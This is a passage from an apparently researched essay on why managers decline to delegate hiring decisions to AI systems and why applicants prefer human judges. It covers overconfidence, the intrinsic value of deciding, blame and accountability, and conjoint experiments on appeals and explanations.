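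Managers were only slightly overconfident, which is a problem for this explanation. On average, they believed they had made 11.5 correct choices out of 20, when they had made 11.2. Men overestimated their score by 0.7 and women not at all, yet men were no less likely to delegate. A manager who thinks she got 11.5 out of 20 right puts her own accuracy, *p*, at 57.5%, while the algorithm's was 67%. If she had known the algorithm's accuracy, she would have expected to gain by delegating, even with her inflated estimate of her own.

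Feedback made even managers who had guessed their scores exactly more likely to delegate. In the researchers' regression, the increase was about 13 points for these managers, plus 3.4 points for every hire by which a manager had overestimated her score. Perhaps managers find it easier to ignore their own suspicion that they are doing little better than chance than a message confirming it. The message also told them outright whether they had been overconfident, which some may have taken as a hint to delegate. Half of those who received it still kept the decision.

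Overconfidence, in the strict sense of overestimating one's own ability, seems to account for only a modest share of the refusals in this experiment. The rest must come from managers who underestimated the algorithm or who wanted to make the decision themselves. Dargnies and colleagues asked managers to estimate their own accuracy but not the algorithm's, so their data can't show how much each of these two reasons contributed.

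Professional recruiters may well be more overconfident than people on Prolific who have just seen 20 practice records. In *Stubborn reliance on intuition and subjectivity in employee selection*, the psychologist Scott Highhouse (2008) blamed employers' resistance to tests and formulas on the beliefs that a good enough judge could predict job performance almost perfectly and that people get better at such predictions with experience. Anyone who expects near-perfect prediction will find a formula with a known error rate disappointing, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. A recruiter who believes that experience improves prediction will count 20 years of interviewing as proof of accuracy, whether or not their predictions were right.

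Overconfidence can also affect which cases people hand over. *Collaboration and delegation between humans and artificial intelligence*, a project description from the University of Cologne, reports on people who could classify images themselves or pass them to an AI system. By delegating the right images, they could have outperformed every other arrangement, including the AI alone. They failed even when they tried hard, because they misjudged which images were difficult: "Humans did not know what they did not know." A recruiter who lets software handle the routine applications and keeps the unusual ones could make the same mistake, since she may misjudge applications that she finds easy.

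### Refusing people as well as machines

The most direct way to separate distrust of machines from the other two reasons is to offer the same person both an AI and a human delegate. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, did this in two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. They separately measured how willing each participant was to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent.

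Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human, even when they knew that these agents performed better. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If they had kept the decision mainly because they distrusted AI, they should have delegated more to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent algorithm aversion may be mostly a general preference for making one's own decisions, and that employers who want managers to use algorithms should address managers' concerns about control as well as their trust in the software.

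The first half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for these two tasks. Distrust specific to machines cannot explain why people also turn down a capable human, let alone why they turn the human down more often. The evidence that people prefer to decide for themselves is weaker, because overconfidence would also lead them to refuse both delegates. Telling participants that the agents perform better may not rule out overconfidence, since a person can accept that an agent beats most people and still consider herself an exception.

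Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) make a related point about choices in general. Someone who is confident in her own choice and worried about what others would choose insists on deciding to get the result she wants, so she would look just like someone who enjoys deciding.

Other experiments have found that people prefer machines to humans for some decisions where one would expect the opposite. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments in which 5,639 participants delegated a moral decision more often to AI than to another person. In an experiment by Chugunova and Luhan that Dargnies and colleagues cite, over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for redistributing money, although they regarded the decisions more favourably when a human had made them.

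These results are easier to reconcile with the polls given that job applicants compare the AI with a recruiter, while a manager compares it with herself. Her refusal is therefore a poor guide to what she thinks of AI.

Surveys of people's reasons also suggest that control matters. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 US adults with experience of AI considered having AI agents carry out 45 tasks at work and in everyday life. Those who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, but those who worried that automation would make a task less fulfilling wanted less. Many described, in their own words, an arrangement in which the AI does most of the work and they keep some oversight or the final say. Schaap, who has run experiments on similar choices, also describes people as trading control against benefits rather than rejecting all algorithms.

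### Putting a price on deciding

Economists distinguish between the instrumental and intrinsic value of a decision right. The instrumental value is the better result a person can get by using the right, and the intrinsic value, *d* in the comparison above, is whatever she would pay for the right on top of that. Intrinsic value is hard to measure because someone who keeps a decision usually also expects a better result.

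Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate into a laboratory game. Participants playing the boss tended to keep their authority even when they would have earned more by handing it over. Researchers using such evidence estimate the taste for deciding as whatever is left after they account for other motives, so an error in measuring one of those motives also distorts the estimate.

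In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated the value people place on deciding from the value of the payments it brings. Each participant stated the terms on which she would only just hand over a decision. Later she was shown the possible payments from keeping it and from handing it over as two plain lotteries, with no decision attached. If she valued the payments from handing over more highly, she had been giving up money to stay in charge, and the difference showed how much. Most participants valued the right to decide in itself.

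Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), use a simpler method with two steps. They first find two lotteries that a person likes equally. One lottery is fixed and pays either 600 points, with a probability of 25%, or 1,600 points, with a probability of 75%, which is worth 1,350 points on average. The other pays 600 points or a larger amount, *X*, with equal probability. At *X* = 2,100 it is also worth 1,350 on average, but it is riskier, so a cautious person will want a higher *X* before she considers it just as good. A program adjusts *X* over ten choices to find the value at which she likes both lotteries equally.

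In the second step she decides whether to choose between those two lotteries herself, at a price, or let an anonymous participant choose for her. The other participant receives a fixed payment and has no stake in the result. Because she likes both lotteries equally, choosing for herself can't improve her prospects. If she is willing to pay to choose anyway, she values choosing for its own sake. The price can also be negative, meaning that she receives a bonus for choosing, so the method can also detect people who would rather not decide.

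The 1,422 participants were willing to pay an average of 67 points to choose for themselves, or 5% of the lottery's value, but the median was only 12 points, or less than 1%. About 54% would pay to choose, giving up 14% of the lottery's value on average. Another 19% wouldn't pay either way, and 27% would pay to have someone else choose. Men would pay more than women on average. Participants' trust in other people made no difference, as expected if the method had removed worries about what the other person would pick.

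Some participants could delegate to a coin toss instead of a person. On average, they were willing to pay half as much to choose for themselves, though still more than zero. People may therefore pay partly to avoid having another person decide for them. This result fits Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's finding that people give up a decision more readily to a machine than to a person, although a coin is not an AI system.

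These figures allow a rough check of whether a taste for deciding could explain the managers' refusal in the hiring experiment. The algorithm's choice was worth £1.34 to a manager on average (0.67 × £2). Five percent of that is about 7p and 14% is about 19p, both less than the 22p that the average manager lost by refusing. If managers had known both accuracy figures, most of those with an ordinary taste for deciding should have delegated.

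But they didn't know, and without that knowledge even a small *d* can matter a great deal. Suppose a manager thinks she is right 57.5% of the time and guesses that the algorithm is right 60% of the time. She expects to gain 5p by delegating, so if she values making the decision herself at 7p, she will refuse. Because the three reasons add up, a manager who is slightly unsure of the software, slightly too sure of herself and slightly fond of deciding may turn down a clearly better algorithm, even though none of these would have been enough alone.

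The calculation is only illustrative, because choosing a lottery differs from choosing an employee. Freundt and colleagues deliberately studied decisions that affect only the person who makes them, whereas a hiring manager decides what happens to someone else. Economists treat the wish to influence others as a separate preference. The method also can't fully identify what people are paying for. Someone who lets a stranger choose doesn't know which lottery she will get, and she may dislike that extra uncertainty. Freundt and colleagues say their experiment cannot distinguish this dislike from a love of choosing.

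### From a £2 prize to a real vacancy

*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments since 2020, finds support for neither general algorithm aversion nor general appreciation. Irlenbusch considers laboratory and online experiments good at showing why people behave as they do, but much less reliable for predicting how often they will do so elsewhere. That seems the right way to read the hiring experiments. The 34% who delegated is not an estimate of how many managers would let software hire for them. Dargnies and colleagues say that their managers were inexperienced and that the job was unusually simple, which may have made the algorithm look better. They expect the effects of feedback and explanation to apply more generally.

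Professionals underuse algorithms even when more than small sums are at stake. Dargnies and colleagues cite a study of inspectors who decide which restaurants to inspect. The inspectors followed an algorithm's recommendations only about half the time, despite a substantial potential gain in efficiency. Many professional forecasters and most clinical psychologists have also done without algorithms that could help them. These cases don't establish which of the three reasons explains the reluctance.

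It is less clear how larger stakes would affect the value people place on deciding. Freundt and colleagues repeated their experiment with students in a Swiss laboratory, where the points were worth considerably more than online, though 1,000 points still came to only five Swiss francs. The students were willing to pay an average of 43 points to decide, not significantly different from the 67 points online, and the median was zero. If people give up a constant share of the value, 5% is trivial for a lottery ticket but a serious amount for a year's salary. Nobody has tested whether the share stays constant over that range.

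A real manager also bears a smaller share of the loss from keeping the decision than a participant does. In the experiment, the manager who kept the decision lost the 22p herself. In a company, the employer bears most of the loss from a weaker hire, while the manager keeps all the satisfaction of having chosen. In the comparison at the start, *V* is what the better hire is worth to the manager herself, and if that is small, even a slight preference for deciding will outweigh a large difference in accuracy. This may partly offset the effect of higher stakes, though a manager who has to work with the new payroll clerk every day has a strong interest in choosing well.

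The manager's reason for refusing AI also affects whether the refusal is a mistake. An overconfident manager is wrong about a fact and would want to know it, but one who values making the decision herself needn't be wrong about anything. Irlenbusch warns against treating all resistance to AI as irrational, since it can express a principled concern for agency or dignity. An employer may still object if a manager's preference for deciding leads to worse hires.

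If overconfidence is the reason, telling managers how often they had been right, which worked in the laboratory, is hard to do in a company. Dargnies and colleagues could tell a manager that she had been right 11 times out of 20 because they knew how both workers in every pair had performed. Employers almost never know how the people they reject would have performed, so a manager can overrate her judgment for an entire career.

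## Responsibility and blame

Participants in the hiring experiments lost a few pence if they chose badly and nobody asked them why, whereas a manager may have to explain a bad hire. If she hires the applicant who scored 91 for the payroll job, and within three months the new clerk has paid dozens of people the wrong amount, her director will want to know how this happened.

A manager is responsible for a hire if she had the authority to decide, because the choice was hers and others can fairly ask her to account for it. She feels responsible if she regards the result as her own doing. She gets the blame if other people hold the result against her. A manager who approved an AI system's recommendation without examining it is responsible for the hire but may not feel that way. Another may feel responsible for a new employee's payroll errors but escape blame because her director never connects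 them with the hiring decision. A recruiter who only signed a form may get the blame for a choice she could not have changed. Legal liability has its own rules.

The prospect of blame could make managers either less or more willing to delegate decisions to software. A manager who must answer for the software's mistakes as if they were her own has a reason to keep the decision, whether or not she enjoys making it. But if others will blame the software instead, she has a reason to delegate, perhaps even when she thinks she would choose better herself.

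### Answering for the machine's mistakes

The best evidence that accountability makes people reject good advice comes from technical support. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury studied 154 support workers at a large Indian technology company that was trying out a new tool. The workers solve computer problems by finding the right set of instructions from more than 7,000. The tool read a description of the problem and listed the sets of instructions most likely to solve it. After the worker picked a set and checked the settings, the tool carried out the instructions. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, though nobody told the workers the exact figure. Most workers had to solve four problems by hand and near-identical versions of them with the tool.

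Only workers with moderate experience solved significantly more problems with the tool. Novices did worse with it, and the most experienced workers did about equally well either way. Both novices and veterans ignored correct suggestions, apparently for different reasons. Novices could not judge whether a suggestion was right. Veterans were the best judges, but in interviews they expressed more confidence in their own knowledge of the company's systems than in the tool, and they felt more accountable for any damage a wrong suggestion might cause.

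Overconfidence and accountability are hard to separate as explanations. Allen and Choudhury could not assign experience at random, and the accountability explanation rests largely on what workers said about themselves. A veteran may find it easier to talk about responsibility than to admit she thinks she knows better. Irlenbusch, more sympathetically, suggests that experts may be acting rationally if they reject advice from a system they don't fully control but must answer for. A senior recruiter could be in the same position. If she follows the software and the hire fails, colleagues may ask why someone with her experience didn't notice, whereas a trainee can say she followed the procedure.

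If people want to avoid blame, they should be most eager to delegate the decisions they least want to make. *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) tested this with 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany. Participants imagined being executives at a large company and had to predict how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants, using eight facts about each. One group learned that the company would promote engineers who scored above a threshold, and the other that it would dismiss those who scored below one. Participants could make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm, and accurate predictions improved their chances of winning a gift voucher. Some had first watched the algorithm make ten predictions and seen its errors. The algorithm's average error was 20.0 points on a 100-point scale, almost the same as the participants' 20.7.

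| | Delegated promotions | Delegated dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the algorithm perform | 22 of 77 (29%) | 25 of 81 (31%) |
| Had seen the algorithm perform | 6 of 59 (10%) | 13 of 71 (18%) |

Overall, 25% of participants delegated dismissals to the algorithm and 21% delegated promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the algorithm perform had a much larger effect, reducing delegation from 30% to 15%. Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that aversion to the algorithm outweighed any wish to avoid blame.

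The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial difference between promotions and dismissals. The results are compatible with the odds of delegation being more than twice as high for dismissals, or somewhat lower. Nobody actually lost a job, and participants had no employee or director to face afterwards. The idea of dismissing people did not by itself lead participants to delegate to the algorithm, but a manager who has to tell someone she knows that they are being dismissed may feel differently.

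### Letting the machine take the blame

Other experiments have found that people use AI to escape responsibility. Hüholt and Szech cite one by Freisinger and Schneider (2024) on a fictional layoff decision. In interviews, participants said they delegated to AI mainly to be relieved of responsibility. People affected by the decision preferred a human to make it.

Participants in Hüholt and Szech's study faced a moral choice between giving $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child and giving $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers carried out the donation for one participant in ten. Participants could instead delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant, but then they would never learn which charity received the money.

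In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 7% of those who could delegate to a person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the US, the figures were 28% and 18%. Most people in both groups kept the decision themselves.

The second experiment included a hypothetical version, in which no money would go to charity. Participants delegated to AI more often when the choice was real (30%) than when it was hypothetical (26%), but delegated to a person less often (16% compared with 21%). Those who delegated rated their responsibility about three quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale than those who did not, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI. Delegating may have reduced their sense of responsibility, or people who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to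 delegate.

Few participants said they were using AI to avoid responsibility. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% the second. Hüholt and Szech suspect that the belief in AI's ability was partly an excuse. In the second experiment, participants who could delegate to AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the choice was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI's ability at 2.47 in both cases.

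Because the researchers assigned participants to these groups at random, participants' existing opinions are unlikely to explain the difference. The difference is small, however, and self-deception is only one possible explanation. People facing a real choice may also think harder about what AI can do, although the researchers told these participants nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had not delegated, so anyone who expected it to decide better than a person was relying on an imitation of other people's decisions.

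Those participants were mostly relieving their own consciences, because no colleague or superior was there to judge them. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Feier and colleagues (2022) on blame from others. People treated a delegator more leniently after a bad financial result if a machine had failed than if a human had.

A manager who delegates a hiring decision to an AI system can't count on being blamed less if it goes wrong. According to Hüholt and Szech, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found that people rewarded others less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person. Observers may disapprove of the choice to use a machine but still blame the person who made it less if the machine fails. Hüholt and Szech also cite Dong and Bocian (2024), who found that people assigned AI more responsibility for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. If that applies to hiring, a manager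 who makes a bad hire on an AI system's recommendation will hold the system more responsible than her director does.

People may also ask a machine for things they would not openly ask of a person. In an experiment by Köbis and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, people were more likely to seek dishonest results through an AI if they could instruct it indirectly, by giving it training examples or a goal. Irlenbusch attributes this to the ambiguity about what they intended. Similarly, a hiring manager who would never write "nobody over 50" could ask the software for applicants who resemble the current team, and let it find what the team members have in common.

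### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid responsibility by not finding out how the software reached its result. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender offering real loans of $10,000. They considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. Some participants received a fixed bonus, while others earned one only if the borrower repaid.

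In *Explanations on Mute*, from Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see an AI's risk ratings of borrowers, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of the ratings. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than the others to see the ratings and less eager to see the explanation. When Chan drew attention to possible bias, these participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. This difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, so they were not just avoiding extra reading. The explanation could reveal bias, and participants who learned that the AI had penalised a borrower for being non-white or female were more likely to override its recommendation, which could cost them their bonus.

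Choosing not to know protects people from blame only if nobody finds out that they had the choice. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) also describes a planned stage in which participants could pay a small amount to cut the bonus of someone who had made a selfish decision. They would set separate penalties for those who knew that the AI took race into account, those who did not know, and those who chose not to find out. Altiorem's summary of the results, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that penalties were 51% higher for those who chose not to find out. A manager who never opened the explanation for the score of 91 may therefore be worse off if her director learns that she could have opened it with one click.

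People can also skip an explanation because they don't see its use. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants what they would pay to learn whether a borrower's high risk rating was due to a two-year gap in employment. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those two years on a full-time professional course. This made the explanation more valuable, because it could now show them that the rating was misleading. Yet they offered 26% less for it. When Chan guided participants through this reasoning, their offers rose by 24%. The recruiters on micro1 who rarely open the interview recordings may likewise be short of time, or may not realise what the recordings could add to what they already know.

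People who sell and use hiring software often acknowledge that it can be biased. King's Business School's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026) describes research by Elisabeth Kelan, a professor of leadership, based on hour-long interviews with 41 technology experts, HR professionals, AI companies and advisers. They sometimes presented AI as a cure for human prejudice and sometimes admitted that it might discriminate, but their concern rarely led them to oppose its use. After mentioning discrimination, they often moved on to audits, legal exposure, brand damage or human review. Kelan calls this "techno-hesitation" and argues that it turns an ethical question into a risk for the company to manage.

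Treating applicants fairly is different from protecting the company from lawsuits and scandal. If the software wrongly rejects an applicant who never learns why, the company has treated her unfairly but runs little risk of either. An audit can reduce discrimination even if the company commissioned it only to protect itself. Kelan studied how people talk about hiring software, not how the software treats applicants.

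### One bad hire, three reporting rules

How the manager behaves after the bad payroll hire depends partly on how her company reports such failures. Suppose that she expects her own choices to turn out badly 30% of the time and the system's choices 20% of the time. If she cares only about blame, she will compare the expected blame for each:

expected blame = chance that the hire fails × blame if it does.

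This example uses invented blame scores from 0 to 10 to show how the rule can matter more than her opinion of the software.

| Reporting rule | Expected blame for her own choice | Expected blame for the system's choice | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| She must defend every hire with her own reasons | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | Refuses the system |
| She must explain a hire only if she overrode the system | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | Complies with it |
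| The company counts any hire the system recommended as the system's | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | Hides behind it |

A hiring manager who must always give her own reasons may refuse to use an AI system, even if she believes it chooses better than she does. If a person she chose herself does badly, she can at least say what impressed her about them. She has no such defence if she relied on a score she can't explain.

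If she has to explain only overrides, she will be blamed less for a bad hire that the system recommended than for one she made against its advice, because the override leaves a record of her argument for the mistake. She will comply unless she thinks the recommended applicant has more than a 75% chance of failing, since 0.75 × 4 is 3.0. To protect herself, she follows the recommendation even when she can see that it is probably wrong, which an observer may mistake for automation bias.

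When the company attributes recommended hires to the system, a hiring manager has no reason to override a recommendation, however much she doubts it. She also has a reason not to look at the system's explanation, like Chan's participants whose bonus depended on repayment. She may even avoid blame for her own choice by rewriting the job requirements until the system recommends the applicant she wanted.

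A hiring manager might think that her own choice of candidate has a 30% chance of failing and the system's choice has a 20% chance. If she would receive 10 points of blame for a failure in either case, her expected blame would be 3.0 points for her own choice and 2.0 for the system's. She would therefore follow the system, and would stop if she came to think its choices were worse than hers. Severe blame need not distort her decision as long as it is equally severe in both cases.

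That is hard to guarantee with a form, because the director's opinions matter too. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountability often makes people work harder and decide better, but that they sometimes decide worse because they anticipate what someone else will prefer. If the director distrusts software, the manager will expect harsher treatment for its failures than for her own, whatever the official rule.

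### The person who signs

Many employers handle responsibility by having a person approve the AI system's output, as in 85% of the uses that employers described in Singapore. A signature shows who approved the result, but not whether that person could have changed it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the human closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and those who built it or chose to use it.

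Suppose a recruiter has to confirm 150 rejections by the end of the day but has time to read only 30 of the applications. She signs off on the other 120 without reading them. If one of those applicants was well qualified and complains, the file will show that the recruiter made the decision, although she only signed off on it.

Loan officers at a large German bank had even less control. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes six years of research at the bank, where an AI system alone decided who got a loan. The officers could not override it, but they had to justify its decisions to customers. The system's reasons were often hard to understand, such as an "unstable financial situation" for someone with a steady income and no open loans. The officers feared losing their standing as experts, so they gave customers more familiar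 reasons, such as a weak credit history, even when these had played no part in the decision. Customers noticed that the explanations did not fit, doubted the officers' competence, and in some cases moved to another bank.

The officers lost credibility over decisions they had not made, which is close to what Elish describes, although the customers were questioning their expertise more than blaming them for the rejection. Earlier experiments by economists, as Maasland and Weißmüller summarise them, also suggest that people affected by a decision tend to blame whoever carries it out and delivers it, not the person responsible for making it. This is compatible with the leniency that Feier and colleagues found, since an executive who hands hiring over to software may be judged leniently when it fails, while the recruiter who signs the rejection letters is not.

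Reviewers may also shift blame to an AI and check its work less carefully. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard et al., 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers presented an AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors and attributed less accountability to individuals and more to the AI. But *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the differences between groups were generally not statistically significant and were large only among managers whose organisations already had "AI employees".

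King's Business School advises employers to establish, before adopting an AI hiring tool, who is accountable for it and who can overrule it. If the recruiter is accountable but only her director can overrule the tool, she will answer for rejections she could not prevent.

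## What applicants and employees want from whoever judges them

Applicants may also care who can overrule the tool, for two different reasons. Ines might want a person to read her application because they could notice the job title the software missed and correct the mistake. Or she might want a decision about her working life to come from someone who has considered her as a person, even if they turn her down. The wish for correction depends on how often the software is wrong, but the wish to be considered as a person would be just as strong if the software never made a mistake.

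Psychologists drew this distinction long before employers used AI, in research on procedural justice (the fairness of how someone makes a decision, rather than of the result). As Wang and colleagues explain, Thibaut and Walker (1975) thought people value a say in a decision because it gives them some control over the result, while Lind and Tyler (1988) thought a procedure also shows people whether those in authority respect them. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found evidence that respect plays a role, since people considered a decision fairer if they had been able to speak, even when they spoke too late to change it.

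Most experiments on hiring have been unable to separate the wish for respect from the wish for accuracy. If applicants who are told that an algorithm will judge them find the procedure less fair than those who are told that a person will, they may care about respect, or they may simply assume that the algorithm makes more mistakes. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to tell applicants how often the algorithm or person is wrong, and vary that error rate independently of who does the judging.

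### Eight choices between hiring systems

Wang and colleagues did this in June 2026 with 1,919 American job seekers, three quarters of whom said that an AI had evaluated them before. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between whole packages of features that the researcher has combined at random. Each job seeker saw two hiring systems side by side, picked the one she would prefer to be judged by, and then did the same for seven more pairs. Six features described each system:

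- who decides: the AI alone, a person after AI screening, or a person with AI advice
- the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejects: 10%, 20% or 30%
- whether it gives a meaningful explanation
- whether applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out)
- whether a person will review a rejection (an appeal)
- whether there is an independent audit for bias

One pair compared an AI that decided alone and wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants with a person who took advice from an AI, gave an explanation and wrongly rejected 30%.

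The features were combined at random, so systems with and without an appeal were otherwise alike on average. Respondents chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without, so an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 15.6 percentage points. The same kind of comparison gives the effect of every other feature.

| Feature | Effect on the chance of being chosen (points) | Change in that effect when the error rate rises from 10% to 30% (points) |
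|---|---|---|
| Human decision (with AI advice or after AI screening) | +27.2 | −4.6 |
| Appeal | +15.6 | +0.1 |
| Opt-out | +12.9 | +0.5 |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 |
| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | +28.5 | |

Having a human make the decision affected respondents' choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. They favoured the human even when the AI had the same stated error rate. The preference was slightly stronger among women (28.9 points) than among men (25.3), and it was about the same whether or not people had been through an AI evaluation.

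These are averages, so they don't mean that every job seeker would accept 20 more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants for a human decision. The choices were also hypothetical. Respondents had to choose one of the two systems, and opting out or appealing took no time or effort.

### Do people want an appeal in order to correct mistakes?

If people value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when a system makes more mistakes. Suppose job seekers believe that half of the qualified applicants whom a system wrongly rejects would win on appeal. Appeals would then correct 5 rejections for every 100 qualified applicants at an error rate of 10%, and 15 at an error rate of 30%. Each extra percentage point of error lowered the chance that respondents chose a system by about 1.4 points, so by a rough calculation, offering an appeal should raise that chance by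 about 7 points at the 10% error rate and 21 points at the 30% rate.

In fact it was worth 15 points in both. Failing to find a difference normally proves little, because an experiment can miss a real one. Wang and colleagues therefore decided in advance to count a change of less than 5 points as negligible, and then checked whether the whole margin of error fell within that limit. It did for the appeal, the opt-out and the audit.

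At the upper end of the margin of error, the appeal produced a rise of 2.2 points. For an effect that small, job seekers would have to believe that an appeal helps no more than about one in thirteen of the people a system wrongly rejects. At an error rate of 10%, such a weak appeal would be worth about one point rather than 15. The experiment therefore rules out the simple theory that people value an appeal in proportion to the mistakes it would correct.

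It doesn't establish that they value it as a sign of respect. Wang and colleagues point out that job seekers may doubt that an appeal would work at a company whose system makes so many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Either belief could cancel out the expected rise. Some respondents may also have counted each "Available" on the screen in the system's favour without considering how it would interact with the error rate. None of the respondents had just lost a job. Earlier research found that people care most about fair procedures when the result goes against them, so an appeal might matter more to someone who had just been rejected.

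The value of a human decision did not rise with the error rate either. It was 28.5 points at an error rate of 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop at 30% is the opposite of what you would expect if people wanted a human to correct errors. But it was not significant under a different statistical model, so it is weak evidence that people want a human less when errors are common.

A better clue is that respondents preferred a human who decides with AI advice to one who decides after AI screening by only 3 points, and that this gap did not grow with the error rate. A human who never sees the applicants an AI screened out can't catch its mistakes about them, so a job seeker who wanted a human mainly to catch mistakes should have strongly preferred AI advice, particularly at an error rate of 30%. Perhaps people value having a human make the final choice, whatever happens before it. Or perhaps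 many did not realise that under "AI screens applicants first, human decides", no human considers the applicants the AI rejects. If so, employers can win most of the approval that comes with a human decision even when AI rejects many applicants before a human sees them.

### The fear of being reduced to numbers

In an influential early account, *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) argued that people see algorithms as reductionist because they turn a person's qualities into numbers and leave out the context. Employees could therefore consider a decision less fair even if their employer had removed bias from it. Binns and colleagues had used a similar complaint as the title of a 2018 paper, *'It's reducing a human being to a percentage'*.

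Someone who complains that a score leaves out her circumstances may mean that the score is probably wrong, or that it is insulting to be judged by a score.

Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such doubts affect how people work in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*. They recruited 1,491 Americans who agreed to do a few minutes of voluntary work, which turned out to be writing a message asking people to donate to a food bank. They told some volunteers that a group of people would evaluate the message, and others that an AI would. Some could also earn up to a dollar for a good evaluation, plus $10 if their message was among the best 20.

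Volunteers who cared less about food shortages than the median participant spent 36 seconds less on the message if an AI rather than a person was going to judge it, and 40 seconds less if they also stood to earn money, a reduction of 12–14%. The more committed volunteers worked just as long for either judge. Paying for performance made people work longer overall, but the small sums on offer did not remove the effect of AI evaluation.

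Unpaid volunteers rated their judge from 0 to 10, and gave the AI about 1.1 points less than the human evaluators for its ability to identify effective messages, 0.7 less for fairness and 0.5 less for transparency. When Abel and colleagues accounted for the ability ratings, the fall in writing time among the less committed shrank by about a quarter, from 41 seconds to roughly 31. The fairness and transparency ratings explained less. So doubt about the AI's competence seems to matter more than perceived unfairness, but most of the effect remains unexplained. Abel and colleagues attribute the rest to the psychological burden of having a machine judge one's work, which is plausible, but the unexplained part of the effect is not evidence for any particular motive.

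To try to remedy this, they told some volunteers, truthfully, that the AI would assess how "sympathetic, emotionally impactful, and relatable" the message was. These volunteers came to believe that the AI would reward emotional language and anecdotes, but they rated it no higher and worked no harder. They may have doubted that a machine can tell whether a message is moving, even when instructed to. A week later, volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median. Those with good scores thought better of their judge, whether human or AI, but they still considered the AI less fair and less effective than people.

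Their doubts about subjective judgments have some basis. IZA@LISER Network's *AI as the evaluator* (2026) describes research by Rilke and Sliwka, who found that LLMs, like people, are too generous in subjective reviews, but do considerably better than people when they have objective data. An employee may reasonably object to an AI that rates her "leadership" but accept one that counts the payroll errors she made.

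People sometimes do more work when an AI evaluates it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found that online workers doing a real task produced more with an AI evaluator than with a human one, but the quality was lower for a given amount of output. They were also more likely to use outside tools such as LLMs, though this did not seem to explain the lower quality. People may be adjusting their work to what they think a machine will notice. An employer who compares teams' output before and after introducing AI appraisal could then see a gain where there is none.

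### Who applies when an AI is the judge

So far the evidence suggests that AI evaluation puts people off. But people compare the AI with the human who would otherwise judge them, and some have good reason to fear that human.

For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci advertised a real job for a web developer in the US in late 2021. They invited all 726 people who expressed interest to answer five interview questions in writing. They told some that an AI would evaluate the answers and others that a hiring team would, and kept everything else the same. Among those told that a hiring team would evaluate them, 52% of women and 60% of men completed the interview. Among those told that an AI would, the completion rate was about 18 percentage points higher for women and about 13 points lower for men.

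So women gained about 30 points relative to men, or 27 after Avery and colleagues controlled for differences such as qualifications. Almost half of this gain came from men dropping out. Women made up 29% of those who finished when an AI was the judge and 22% when people were, although that difference could be due to chance.

To find out why, Avery and colleagues surveyed 129 people in the American tech workforce. Women expected more bias against themselves from a hiring team than from an AI, while men expected about the same from both. Irlenbusch describes a study by Pethig and Kroenung (2023) in which women were more likely to choose an algorithm when the human alternative was a man. Irlenbusch concludes that people may trust an AI only because they distrust the person it would replace. In the experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, workers also chose the algorithm more often when they knew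 it ignored gender.

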